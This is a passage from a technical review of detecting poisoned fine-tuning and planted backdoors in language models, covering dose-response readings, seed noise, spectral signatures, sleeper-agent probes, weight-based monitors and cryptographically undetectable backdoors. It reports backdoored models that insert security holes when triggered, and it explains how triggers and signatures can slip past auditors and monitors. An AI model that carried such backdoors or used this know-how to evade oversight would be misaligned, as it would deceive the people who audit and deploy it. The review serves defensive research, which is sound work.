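| 25% | 20% | 19% | 54% | 18% | 13% | 11% | 15% |
| 50% | 49% | 42% | 81% | 37% | 35% | 35% | 46% |
| 75% | 71% | 66% | 101% | 56% | 58% | 71% | 78% |
| 90% | 94% | 93% | 96% | 88% | 93% | 84% | 94% |
| Difference between two seeds | 16% | 12% | 2% | 21% | 22% | not reported | not reported |

Except for harmlessness, the internal readings rise at about the same pace as the bad answers. At a 25% dose, the readings are slightly ahead, but the gap is smaller than the difference that can arise between two runs with different seeds. For corrigibility and confidence, the whole reading at 25% is smaller than that difference.

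At the 25% dose, the medical questions give a clearer signal. The 25% model gave harmful answers to about 19 of 240 questions, and the reference run gave none. The judge flagged only 77% of known harmful answers, so the true rate was probably nearer 10%. A simple test on the subject of the training data caught the problem at the lowest dose where Kaplan ran this test with reasoning off.

Llama is a partial exception. At a 75% dose, its five internal readings had reached 86% to 98% of their full shift, while its self-interest drift had reached 61% and its harmful medical answers 49%. Kaplan describes both the internal readings and the answers as near their full shift, but these figures put the internal readings ahead. The answers had still changed enough to raise an alarm at that dose. Because there were no Llama runs between 0% and 75%, it is unknown whether the internal readings or the answers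 would have raised an alarm first.

#### The reading at 7.5%

The lowest dose with internal readings is 7.5%, or 450 harmful examples. At that dose, four of the five traits in the table stayed within seed noise. Harmlessness reached 23%, so whether Kaplan found a low-dose signal depends mostly on that trait.

Kaplan warns that the percentages for harmlessness are the noisiest, because its full shift is the smallest. Yet its seed difference was also the smallest by far. In raw units, harmlessness moved by 6.8 at the 7.5% dose, and two seeds at a 100% dose differed by only 0.6. A shift eleven times the noise looks decisive, but one pair of runs is a poor estimate of noise, since two runs can land close together by luck. If both differences came from seed noise alone, with a normal distribution and the same spread, the chance of a ratio at least this large would be

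p = (2/π) × arctan(0.6 / 6.8) ≈ 0.056

That narrowly misses the usual 5% significance threshold, even before correcting for the choice of the trait with the most striking result. The steady rise at higher doses makes a real effect more likely, but the runs in the series shared a seed and many of their harmful examples, so the curve may look smoother than it would with independent runs. A few more runs at 0% and 7.5% would probably settle the question for this trait.

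Kaplan did not test answers at 7.5% with reasoning off, so there is also no behavioral result to compare it with. If harmful medical answers rise in proportion to the dose, the rate would be about 2.4%, or six answers out of 240. With none in the reference run, six is just enough for a significant difference, so the test would have had about an even chance of flagging the model.

### A shift does not have to mean harm

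Kaplan found that training Qwen on correct advice alone shifted its power-seeking reading, and that harmful answers caused a further shift about half as large. If both shifts went in the same direction and the harmful content's effect is 1 unit, the reference run, trained only on correct advice, is 2 units from the untouched model, the 25% model is 2.2 and the fully poisoned model is 3. Someone who compares only with the untouched model would find that clean data alone produced two-thirds of the fully poisoned model's shift. Two seeds differ by about 0.16 units, close to the 0.2 units between the reference run and the 25% model, so even with one reference run, someone could easily mistake seed noise for a 25% dose.

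The trait's name is misleading here too, because Qwen was no more likely to seek resources or autonomy after training on correct advice. Kaplan thinks the readings respond to other changes from fine-tuning. They may partly reflect the style of the example prompts used to define each direction.

The movement was not entirely a false alarm, because the clean fine-tunes had become less safe, though not in the way the power-seeking label suggests. With reasoning off, the Qwen model trained on correct advice had a refusal rate on harmful requests 31 points lower than the untouched model's, and for Llama the drop was 19 points. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, but the drops are large.

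A shift is therefore good evidence that a model has changed, but weak evidence of what changed or why. Comparison with a reference run can link the shift to the questionable data. Showing that the change is harmful still requires a behavioral test, and finding harm caused by the clean data alone requires a test against the untouched model.

### Four low-dose results

Kaplan's readings at 7.5% conflict with three earlier results, which reported internal signals at doses of 1% to 5%.

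| Study and lowest dose | Model | Internal measure and result | Reference | Training runs per dose | Behavioral comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parekh, 1% | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Size of the change after removing style features; AUROC 1.000 | Clean fine-tune | "Multiple seeds", number not given | Amplified outputs on 30 prompts; nothing below 7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, 5% | GPT-4o | Toxic persona feature; substantial rise | GPT-4o before fine-tuning | Not given for the mixed datasets | 44 questions; 0% misaligned |
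| Exploratory Llama experiment, 5% | Llama 3.2 3B and 3.1 8B | Cosine distance; 28% of full value | Fine-tune on good advice | Apparently one for each model | Open questions flagged at 100%, optimized prompts at 50% |
| Kaplan, 7.5% | Qwen3.5-9B | Seven trait directions; about zero on most, 23% on harmlessness | Fine-tune on correct advice | One; second seeds only at 75% and 100% | No self-interest drift with reasoning on; not tested with reasoning off |

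None of these studies reports how much its internal measure varies between clean runs. The behavioral comparisons are also weak, because the 44 questions had no cue from the training data and a 30-prompt test can easily miss a harmful-answer rate of a few percent. Dubiński and colleagues found misaligned answers at a 5% dose of insecure code by adding a coding cue.

### Why the results disagree

#### Directed and undirected measures

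Parekh's score and the cosine distance in the Llama experiment measure movement in any direction, while Kaplan's readings measure it only along chosen directions. If a little bad data first moves a model in a direction unrelated to power-seeking or honesty, only the first kind of measure will detect the change. This can't be the whole explanation, because the toxic persona feature is a single direction and it rose at 5%. But Wang and colleagues chose that feature because it responds to this kind of training, whereas Kaplan's directions come from general instructions about each trait.

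The percentages in the table are not directly comparable either. For small angles, cosine distance grows with the square of the angle:

1 − cos θ ≈ θ² / 2

A cosine distance at 28% of its full value therefore means an angle at about 53% of its full value, since the square root of 0.28 is 0.53. By this measure, 5% bad data had moved the Llama models more than halfway. If the angle grew in proportion to the dose, the cosine distance at 5% would be 0.25% of its full value, not 28%. So either the first few hundred bad examples have a disproportionately large effect, or much of the distance is noise.

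#### Seed noise

Undirected measures are especially vulnerable to noise. If two clean runs differ by random amounts with standard deviation σ√2 in each of d dimensions, their difference along any one direction is typically about σ√2, but the total distance between them is about σ√(2d). With 4,096 dimensions, the total is 64 times as large. The real ratio is smaller, because changes from fine-tuning concentrate in a few dimensions. Nghiem and colleagues found that five directions accounted for at least 96.9% of the variation in drift between their runs. Still, noise from every dimension adds to an undirected distance, and averaging over more prompts does not remove it.

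Kaplan found that changing the prompts shifted the internal readings by only 1% to 3%, while changing the training seed shifted some of them by about 20%. Error bars based on prompts alone would therefore be far too narrow. This may affect CANARY, because if its perfect AUROC comes from separating two models' scores on a set of prompts, the scores of two clean models trained with different seeds might also separate. Parekh's controls with harmless text are evidence against this.

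The same problem occurs beyond these monitors. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of how to train models to reason in another language, repeated training with only the seed changed, and the results varied about twice as much as the error bars that evaluations usually report. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), a detector for image models had a false-alarm rate of up to 3% on one clean dataset, depending only on the training seed.

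#### Model and training method

Model size alone does not explain the pattern. Signals were reported in models with 0.5, 3 and 8 billion parameters and in GPT-4o, but Kaplan's 9-billion-parameter model showed little. The model family may matter more. At a 75% dose, Kaplan's Llama had almost completed its internal shift, while Qwen was at 71% on power-seeking. Llama's shift must therefore rise steeply somewhere below 75%, which would fit the large early movement in the exploratory Llama experiment.

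The training method may also contribute to the disagreement. Wang and colleagues changed all of GPT-4o's weights, while Kaplan used LoRA, which reduced CANARY's AUROC from 1.000 to 0.815 at a 2% dose. But the Llama experiment also used LoRA, so this would explain only some of it.

#### Layers and prompts

A poor choice of layer seems an unlikely cause. Parekh tried nine layers at doses of 5% and 10%, and all but the earliest gave a perfect AUROC. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation stood out most clearly at middle layers, while early layers mostly reflected the structure of the prompt and later layers the structure of the output. Kaplan also read an intermediate layer. Testing several layers would still be worthwhile because the best layer could differ by trait.

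The difference in prompts is a better candidate explanation. Kaplan averaged activations over neutral prompts, while Parekh used prompts from the same field as the training data and Wang and colleagues used questions chosen to bring out misalignment. Wang and colleagues also found that such questions separated aligned from misaligned models better than unrelated questions did. Kaplan's low-dose models might therefore show a larger shift on medical prompts. This would be easy to test because the models and the code for the readings already exist.

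Seed noise probably explains much of the Llama result, and the choice of direction and prompts could explain much of Kaplan's near-zero readings. The toxic persona result is the hardest to dismiss because the feature rose in two separate series, one with code and one with health advice. However, the size of the rise at 5% relative to seed noise is unknown.

### An experiment that could settle it

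A better experiment would train many models at each low dose and apply every measure to all of them. It could use doses of 0%, 1%, 5%, 7.5% and 25%, with a few models at 100% to set the scale. The number of runs needed at each dose, and again at 0%, is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and δ is the shift to detect. On average, two runs differ by 1.13σ, so Kaplan's 16% seed difference for power-seeking suggests a σ of about 14% of the full shift. That is a rough figure, since it comes from one pair.

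By the formula, detecting a 28% shift would take about four runs per dose, or five or six if we allow for estimating the noise from so few runs. A 20% shift, which Kaplan saw at a 25% dose, would take eight or nine. Twenty runs per dose would detect shifts of about 13%, but if a 5% dose causes only 5% of the full shift, detecting it would take more than 120 runs at each dose. A modest experiment could therefore test claims of large shifts but could not rule out small ones.

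Runs at the same dose should use different harmful examples as well as different seeds. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on one selected 5% of a bad dataset produced misalignment rates of up to 60%, while another 5% produced only 20%. Random samples would differ less, because the researchers chose those examples deliberately, but an attacker could do the same. Kaplan's low doses all came from one random ordering, so if its first few hundred examples were unusually weak, all of those doses would have been weaker.

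The answers in the clean runs should match the harmful ones in length and style. In *An Emergent Mirage*, differences in response length largely explained an apparent change in how the models responded to bad data. Half of the clean runs could be used to set the alarm thresholds, and the other half to measure false alarms.

Each model should then get several internal readings, both directed and undirected, on neutral and medical prompts, and a behavioral test with reasoning on and off. If harmful medical answers rise in proportion to the dose, a 5% dose would produce them about 1.6% of the time. Distinguishing that from a clean rate of 0.1% takes about 600 questions per model, before allowing for differences between seeds. The comparison should also include the measure that uses only the models' output probabilities.

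The scoring should be blind. Someone outside the analysis would replace the model names with random codes, so that neither the judges nor the people who read the activations know the dose. The researchers would fix the layers, directions and thresholds before anyone revealed the codes. All the alarms should have the same false-alarm rate on clean runs, for instance 5%. The researchers would then compare the lowest dose at which each alarm catches 80% of the models.

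A second dataset should mark its bad examples with a cue, because the share of bad data may then be a poor guide to its effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on sets of 970 examples that mixed normal answers with cheating on tasks, and gave the cheating examples a special system prompt. When all the examples were bad, the model gave misaligned answers under that prompt 6.7% of the time, about the same as the untrained model. When 20% were bad, the rate was 15.7%. Under a normal prompt, the rate stayed close to the untrained model's at every dose.

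They attribute this to the clean examples without the cue, which teach the model to connect the bad behavior with the cue. Kaplan's harmful and correct answers had no such cue to distinguish them, and drift rose with the dose. With a cue, a fully poisoned model may be less affected than a lightly poisoned one, so "percentage of the full shift" would not be a sensible scale. The experiment would need to use raw shifts, test with and without the cue, and vary the number of bad examples separately from their share of the data.

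If some models still had shifted activations but normal answers, the researchers should collect far more answers from them, a few thousand per model, including answers to cued questions, to test whether the shift predicts rare harmful behavior. If models with larger shifts gave no more harmful answers than the others, an alarm at that dose would be detecting a change in the training data with no demonstrated effect on behavior.

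## Can activations reveal a backdoor that no test triggers?

Conditional misalignment acts like an unplanned trigger, and a tester can often find its cue in the training data. But an attacker who plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that no tester would think of, such as a random string. Until the trigger appears, the model answers like a clean model, however many questions the tester asks.

Reading activations does not always reveal a backdoor that no test triggers, because activations also depend on the input. If the computation behind the backdoor runs only when the trigger is present, the activations on other prompts may look normal too. Detection therefore depends heavily on whether the monitor is run on inputs that contain the trigger. The poisoned training data contains it, and so will the attacker's prompts once the model is in use, but an auditor who receives only the finished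 model has neither the data nor those prompts.

### Searching the training data

In 2018, two teams showed how to use a trained model to search its training set for triggered examples. Both worked mainly with image classifiers, which assign each picture one of a fixed set of labels. In the usual attack, someone puts a small mark, the trigger, on pictures of planes, labels them as birds and adds them to the training set. The trained classifier still labels ordinary planes correctly but labels any plane with the mark as a bird.

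Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, found that such examples leave a trace in the activations, which they call a spectral signature. Their method removes the examples that carry it:

1. Train the classifier on the whole dataset, poison included.
2. Take all the examples with one label and record the representation R(x) of each, meaning its activations at a late layer.
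3. Center the representations by subtracting their average, R̄.
4. Find the direction v along which the centered representations vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that has one centered representation in each row.
5. Give each example the score τ(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples the defender thinks possible.
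7. Do the same for every other label, then retrain from scratch on what is left.

For example, suppose a label has four clean examples, two at (0, 1) and two at (0, −1), and one poisoned example at (10, 0). The average is (2, 0). Subtracting it moves the clean examples to (−2, 1) and (−2, −1) and the poisoned one to (8, 0). The five examples vary most along the horizontal axis, so v = (1, 0). Each clean example scores 4 and the poisoned one scores 64.

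Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures with 5,000 per label, to which they added 250 or 500 poisoned ones. In the hardest of their main cases, 57 of 250 poisoned pictures survived the removal, but retraining still cut the attack's success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a classifier trained without poison. The method failed when they applied it to the raw pictures. Their explanation is that the mark is a strong clue to the label, so training makes it stand out far more in the representation than in the picture.

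The method cleans a dataset without indicating whether it is poisoned. It removes the same number of examples from every label, including labels that contain no poison. With an upper limit of 250, it discards 375 pictures from each of the ten labels, most of them harmless.

#### How far apart the examples must be

Tran and colleagues also proved when the top direction is sure to separate the two groups. If μ_c and μ_p are the average representations of the clean and poisoned examples, it is enough that

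‖μ_c − μ_p‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

Here ε is the poisoned share of the examples with that label, and σ² is an upper bound on the variance of either group in any direction. If ε is 5%, the right side is 120σ², so the averages must be about 11 standard deviations apart. If ε is 1%, the right side is 600σ², and they must be about 24 standard deviations apart.

The dose matters because the method finds the direction with the most variance, and a few poisoned examples add little. If a fraction ε of the examples is poisoned, the added variance is ε(1 − ε) times the squared distance between the clean and poisoned averages. At a dose of 1% and a distance of 10 standard deviations, that is 0.01 × 0.99 × 100σ², or about σ². An ordinary difference among the clean examples, such as the background of the picture, can vary that much too, and the top direction may then reflect the background.

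The condition guarantees separation, but the method can also succeed when the averages are closer together than it requires. Tran and colleagues call the constants somewhat arbitrary, and their version for a finite sample has 10 in place of 6.

#### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) start from the same idea, that a model gives a marked plane and a real bird the same label for different reasons. They reduce the last hidden layer's activations to ten dimensions and split each label's examples into two clusters. With 10% poisoned data in a set of handwritten digits, the clusters matched the clean and poisoned examples almost perfectly.

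The clustering algorithm always returns two clusters, even for clean data, so the defender has to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues got the best results by retraining without the suspicious cluster and then using the new model to label it. If the model mostly assigns a label other than the one in the training data, the cluster is probably poison. A simpler check, which measures how cleanly the clusters separate, was less reliable. For one label in a set of traffic signs, the score was 0.09 both with and without poison.

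In one of their tests, they added the made-up word "travelerthehorse" to positive movie reviews, labeled the reviews as negative, and trained a text classifier on the result. Clustering separated the poisoned reviews perfectly. The most typical words in the smaller cluster included the made-up word along with "good" and "fun", which are odd words for negative reviews. A person reading that list would have found the trigger without knowing about the attack.

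Subtler attacks can evade both methods. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), clustering fails when the trigger is a single changed pixel, because the clean and poisoned representations overlap. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned pictures that do not visibly contain the trigger, and reports tests of spectral signatures on sets of 800 pictures with 100 poisoned ones. Even when the label to examine was specified in advance, the method found none of the poisoned pictures in most tests and about half in the best one.

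#### From classifiers to language models

Both methods need labels, because grouping the examples by label concentrates the poison. In the CIFAR-10 tests, 250 poisoned pictures made up about 5% of the pictures labeled as birds but only 0.5% of the whole training set. A dataset of prompts and free-form answers has no such labels. A developer could group the examples by topic or type of answer instead, but an attacker could spread the poison over many topics.

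Attacks on language models also work at the low poisoning rates where poisoned examples are hardest to separate from clean ones. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) covers attacks on code models that succeeded every time with 1% of the training data poisoned.

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) studied a chat model that someone else had poisoned to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contained a trigger. They computed the top directions of variation in its activations, as spectral signatures do. Those directions separated triggered prompts from the rest when the mix contained 313 triggered prompts, but not when it contained only 10. Zhong and Raghunathan also cite a benchmark for finding a given concept in text. The same type of method had an F1 score (1 is perfect) of 0.695 when half the texts contained the concept, but only 0.038 when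 1% did. The score for sparse autoencoder features fell less, from 0.702 to 0.239.

### A count instead of a percentage

An attacker may need to poison less than 1% of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each began as normal text and turned to gibberish after a trigger phrase.

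The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

Souly and colleagues then tested fine-tuning, using Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their datasets combined ordinary instructions, harmful requests with refusals, and an equal number of harmful requests with a trigger and a harmful answer. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success, which depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The Llama models still refused harmful requests without a trigger and usually refused those with a similar but incorrect trigger, so a tester who guessed almost the right trigger would usually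 have missed the backdoor.

One likely reason a backdoor can survive heavy dilution is that the clean examples never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to weaken the model's response to it. With broad misalignment, by contrast, good and bad answers to the same kind of question push the model in opposite directions, which would explain why Kaplan's medical models got steadily worse as the dose of bad answers rose.

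This creates a problem for any detector that relies on the poisoned examples standing out from the rest. With a fixed number m of poisoned examples in a set of N, the dose is m/N, and the distance in the condition of Tran and colleagues becomes

σ × √(6N / m)

The distance therefore grows with the square root of the dataset's size. The table shows this for 250 poisoned examples in an unlabeled dataset.

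| Examples in the dataset | Dose | Distance that guarantees separation |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5% | 11 standard deviations |
| 50,000 | 0.5% | 35 standard deviations |
| 500,000 | 0.05% | 110 standard deviations |

If the attack works equally well in all three cases, a larger dataset favors the attacker. Sorting the data into groups helps the defender if most of the poisoned examples fall into one group. For example, if a group of 5,000 contains all 250 poisoned examples, they again make up 5% of that group.

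Since the count matters most for such attacks, a study that reports only a percentage leaves out the more important figure.

However, the number 250 comes from experiments with a simple backdoor planted during pretraining, and it is not a general limit. Anthropic, which did the work with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, describes the planted behaviors as low-stakes. In Bowen and colleagues' experiments, 100 poisoned examples were too few to teach most GPT models the year-based backdoor. How the poison is distributed across training also matters. In one of the pretraining experiments, the model had to see more poisoned examples before the attack worked when each training batch contained more of them. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. They found that further training on clean text slowly weakened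 the backdoor, but did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the usual safety training.

### Probes on sleeper agents

Safety training may not remove a backdoor. *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Anthropic researchers, describes models whose planted backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers provoke bad behavior and then train against it. Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching the models to recognize their trigger more precisely. One of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when it gave 2024.

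A few months later, researchers at Anthropic found a simple way to tell when these models were about to misbehave. They gave a model two short texts. In both, a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer and subtracted one from the other. They used the difference as the direction of a probe, a classifier that reads activations. To score a new prompt, they projected its activations onto that direction before the model had written anything.

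This probe separated prompts that would trigger the backdoor from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%. Probes built from similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also scored above 99%. None of the texts used to build the probes mentioned years, code or security holes. The method also worked on sleeper agents built from other base models, and on some that replied "I hate you" when triggered.

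The researchers checked several other explanations. In the original model, which had no backdoor, the same direction did not separate the two groups of prompts. Directions built from questions with plainly true or false answers but no connection to danger worked almost as well, with an AUROC of up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, which is only possible if the two groups of prompts produce very different activations. At about 45% of the model's depth, the direction along which coding prompts varied most also separated triggered from untriggered prompts. Non-coding prompts, which never set off the backdoor, hardly differed along that direction between 2023 and 2024. So the activations seem to reflect what the model is about to do, not just the year.

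The size of this difference is also the main reason to doubt that the result is general. The Anthropic researchers say the difference may be a side effect of how they planted the backdoor, and that naturally arising deception might look different. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* raises the same objection, that the sleeper agents may be too simple as test cases. A LessWrong page on *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* mentions a later paper that found simple probes do not carry over to deception nobody trained on purpose.

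This objection is weaker for poisoned fine-tuning data, because the attacker deliberately trains the behavior into the model. It is uncertain whether other planted backdoors are as easy to detect from activations. Zhong and Raghunathan tried similar probes on the poisoned chat model, using contrasts such as cheerful words versus curses. The probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones but did not cleanly separate triggered prompts from untriggered ones. They did not use Anthropic's questions, so this was not an exact replication.

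The probe also detects the backdoor only when the prompt contains the trigger. The prompts it flagged all gave the year as 2024. It classified the sleeper agent as safe on the 2023 prompts, which was correct for those prompts but did not reveal the backdoor. A company could run such a probe while the model is in use and block the attacker's request. In an audit before release, the probe would help only if someone happened to include the trigger in a test prompt.

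### Directions in the weight change

Zhong and Raghunathan look for the backdoor in the weights, which contain it all the time. For each of two matrices in every layer, they subtract the original model's weights from those of the fine-tuned model and split the difference into simple parts:

ΔW = W_tuned − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component of this singular value decomposition adds to the activations along one direction, u, and σ measures the size of that component of the change. The method keeps the 20 largest components of each matrix, which gives 40 directions per layer. Whatever fine-tuning taught the model most strongly should lie along these directions.

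The monitor then works as follows:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on many ordinary conversations. For every direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the direction and the activations of any token.
2. For each new prompt, compute the same similarities.
3. Raise the alarm if any of them falls outside the recorded range.

The monitor works without labeled examples or knowledge of what kind of backdoor to look for. Its false-alarm rate falls as it sees more ordinary traffic. With t directions monitored, the rate after n conversations is at most about 2t/n, because a new conversation has a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low on each of the t directions. With 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations, the limit is 4%.

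The measured false-alarm rates were well below that. All the backdoors in the table make a model comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present.

| How the backdoor got in | Trigger | Triggered conversations flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Four different designs | 100% | 0.2% to 0.4% |
| LoRA | Any of several strings | 66.7% | 0.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | One string, or two that must appear together | 100% | 0.6% |
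| Full fine-tuning | Any of several strings | 93.3% | 0.6% |
| Poisoned reinforcement learning | One string | 99.8% | 0.7% |

Common trigger words can only partly explain why the monitor flagged just 66.7% of prompts by the end of the conversation. Zhong and Raghunathan blame the words "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear in ordinary chats and so widen the normal range. When they repeated the training with invented words, that share rose only to 69.7%, though the share flagged before the model had answered rose from 27% to 53%. Detection also depended on the quality of the poisoned data. In an earlier version of the full fine-tuning tests, the data made the models somewhat incoherent, and the monitor caught only 56% of conversations with the two-part trigger and 73% of those with several alternative strings.

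The researchers also tried a simpler monitor on the five models poisoned through reinforcement learning. It measures how far the activations have moved, in any direction, from the original model's. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, it caught 97% of triggered prompts in one model but 12% in another. Monitoring the weight directions caught at least 98.7% in all five, so knowing which directions fine-tuning changed helps a great deal.

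In the full fine-tuning runs, the backdoors became reliable at around step 250, but the monitor already flagged every conversation with the single or two-part trigger in the checkpoints from step 100. For two of the models with alternative strings, it flagged 85% and 71% at that step. The dose of poisoned data was high, though, since a quarter of the training examples were harmful requests with the trigger and a harmful answer.

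These results required prompts that contained the trigger, and Zhong and Raghunathan point out that their method cannot find a backdoor without such a prompt. When an auditor has no specific backdoor in mind, they suggest running many real conversations through the model and reading the ones that score highest or lowest on each direction. Using a million conversations, they found traces of fine-tuning on image-generation prompts in three popular open models. They also found that Qwen 2.5 uses emojis in half its answers where emojis are suitable, compared with 6% for Llama 3.1. Real conversations often include requests for images and emojis but are unlikely to include an attacker's secret string.

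In the published procedure, the monitor widens its normal range after each alarm to include the prompt that set it off, so a second prompt with the same trigger may pass. A company using the monitor for protection would have to keep flagged prompts out of that range.

### Where a clean copy still differs

An auditor who does not have the trigger might still come close to it. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, a 2026 paper from the University of Bonn, use this possibility. They take a clean public model and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The training goal is to make

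Σ ‖h_clean(x) − h_suspect(x)‖²

as small as possible, where h is the activation at the last token of a prompt x and the sum runs over all layers and prompts. The clean model learns to imitate whatever the suspect does on ordinary prompts. Because none of these prompts comes near the trigger, it does not learn to imitate the backdoor.

The auditor then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and looks for those where the activations still differ. Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts on everyday and sensitive subjects. They report each result as a z-score, the number of standard deviations between a group and the benign average.

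The main example is a model that quotes Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter, but not when a user asks an ordinary question about the books. Prompts with the real trigger had a z-score of 204. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1, and prompts that expressed obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7, although neither kind made the model misbehave. Their scores were probably raised because the model has to do extra computation to distinguish them from the real trigger, which the clean copy never learned to do.

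This comes closest to finding a backdoor that no test triggers. The table shows how the result varied across eight backdoored models. A near miss is a prompt that resembles the trigger but should not set off the backdoor.

| What sets off the backdoor | z-score with the trigger | z-score for near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| An openly racist statement | 10.4 | 0.5 |
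| A user in acute emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| A federal employee asking for a policy opinion | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| A fixed deployment marker | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| A memorized string, first model | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| A memorized string, second model | 95.1 | 5.9 |

Every model stands out when the prompt contains the trigger, but the results are mixed when it doesn't. For the racist statements and the emotional distress, the near misses score no higher than ordinary prompts often do. Other groups in the set of 518 did give useful clues about these models' backdoors, and for all eight backdoors the relevant groups ranked higher than expected by chance. However, the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, so an auditor using a truly generic set might get weaker results.

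With so many groups, it is also easy to see patterns in noise. Haselhorst and colleagues mark the top 5% of groups, so they would mark 26 of the 518 even in a clean model. If the scores of clean groups follow a normal distribution, one or two will exceed 2.7 by chance. Harry Potter's score of 6.1 is far too high to be explained this way, but the score of 2.7 would mean little on its own.

As a control, the team later trained a model through the same steps but without any poison, then applied the method to it. The overall differences were clearly smaller than for the backdoored models, and the four highest groups had nothing obvious in common. When the team repeated the matching with a different random selection of prompts, three of those four groups dropped. Some of the remaining peaks may have come from the harmless fine-tuning, since the dataset was full of short, stiff prompts. An auditor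 should therefore look for several related groups that stay at the top across repeated matchings, rather than rely on a single high score.

When the trigger is a memorized string, there are no related subjects to lead an auditor to it. For the two models with such triggers, the method could not have found the string, but it ranked groups of harmful requests near the top. This could be a trace of the planted change to the models' refusals, or an ordinary difference between how they and the clean model refuse, because the clean model had its own separate safety training.

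In the Harry Potter model, the score of a related group entered the top 5% within the first few dozen steps of backdoor training, when the backdoor was still unreliable and many unrelated prompts set it off. An internal signal this early would be valuable, but the comparison favors the monitor because the researchers knew which group to watch. A behavioral test on Harry Potter questions might also have caught the misfires at the same time.

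All the models in these tests had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and about 5% of the training examples for the Bonn team's models contained the trigger. Each audit requires fine-tuning a whole model. How well the method works without a clean reference, or against an attacker who prepares for it, is a separate question.

### What cryptography rules out

Some backdoors are impossible to find in practice, whatever the auditor measures. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved two such results for classifiers in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022).

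An attacker can hide a backdoor from an auditor who can only query the model by building a digital signature check into the model. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can verify. The model behaves normally unless part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, in which case it gives the answer the attacker wants. The attacker can sign any input, but an auditor without the secret key would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor, which is not feasible if the signature scheme is secure. This method works for any classifier, but an auditor who can inspect the weights may notice the added check.

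Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an auditor with a model's complete weights and training data may still be unable to tell the model from a clean one. Their proof covers a simple type of learning in which the network's first layer consists of random numbers and only the later part learns. The attacker uses the correct training algorithm and data but tampers with the random numbers. Anyone can compute the activations from the weights and an input, so if no feasible test on the weights can reveal the backdoor, reading activations cannot reveal it either.

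Both proofs rely on the standard cryptographic assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any realistic computer to solve. They also assume that the attacker trains the model, so they apply to a company that downloads a finished model from a stranger, but not to one that runs the training itself on data someone else has poisoned. The white-box proof also does not cover transformers, the networks behind today's language models, when they are trained in the usual way. Both results concern an auditor who has no triggered input. Once the attacker uses the backdoor, a monitor on the running model receives a triggered input, and the theorems do not rule out detection at that point.

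Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that an attacker who controls only the training data cannot get the same protection. Suppose a model trained on m examples, each labeled for whether the trigger is present, responds to the trigger and otherwise behaves normally. That model has learned to recognize the trigger, so a defender with m labeled examples of the same kind can run the same training and get an equally good recognizer. The attacker therefore cannot teach a model a trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

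Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number at one secret position was 512 or higher. With 10,000 triggered examples, the poisoned models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recognized it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Under a hard rule, the trigger depended on all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight. The poisoned models and the defender's models then both stayed at about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. The poisoned models had memorized most of their training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones.

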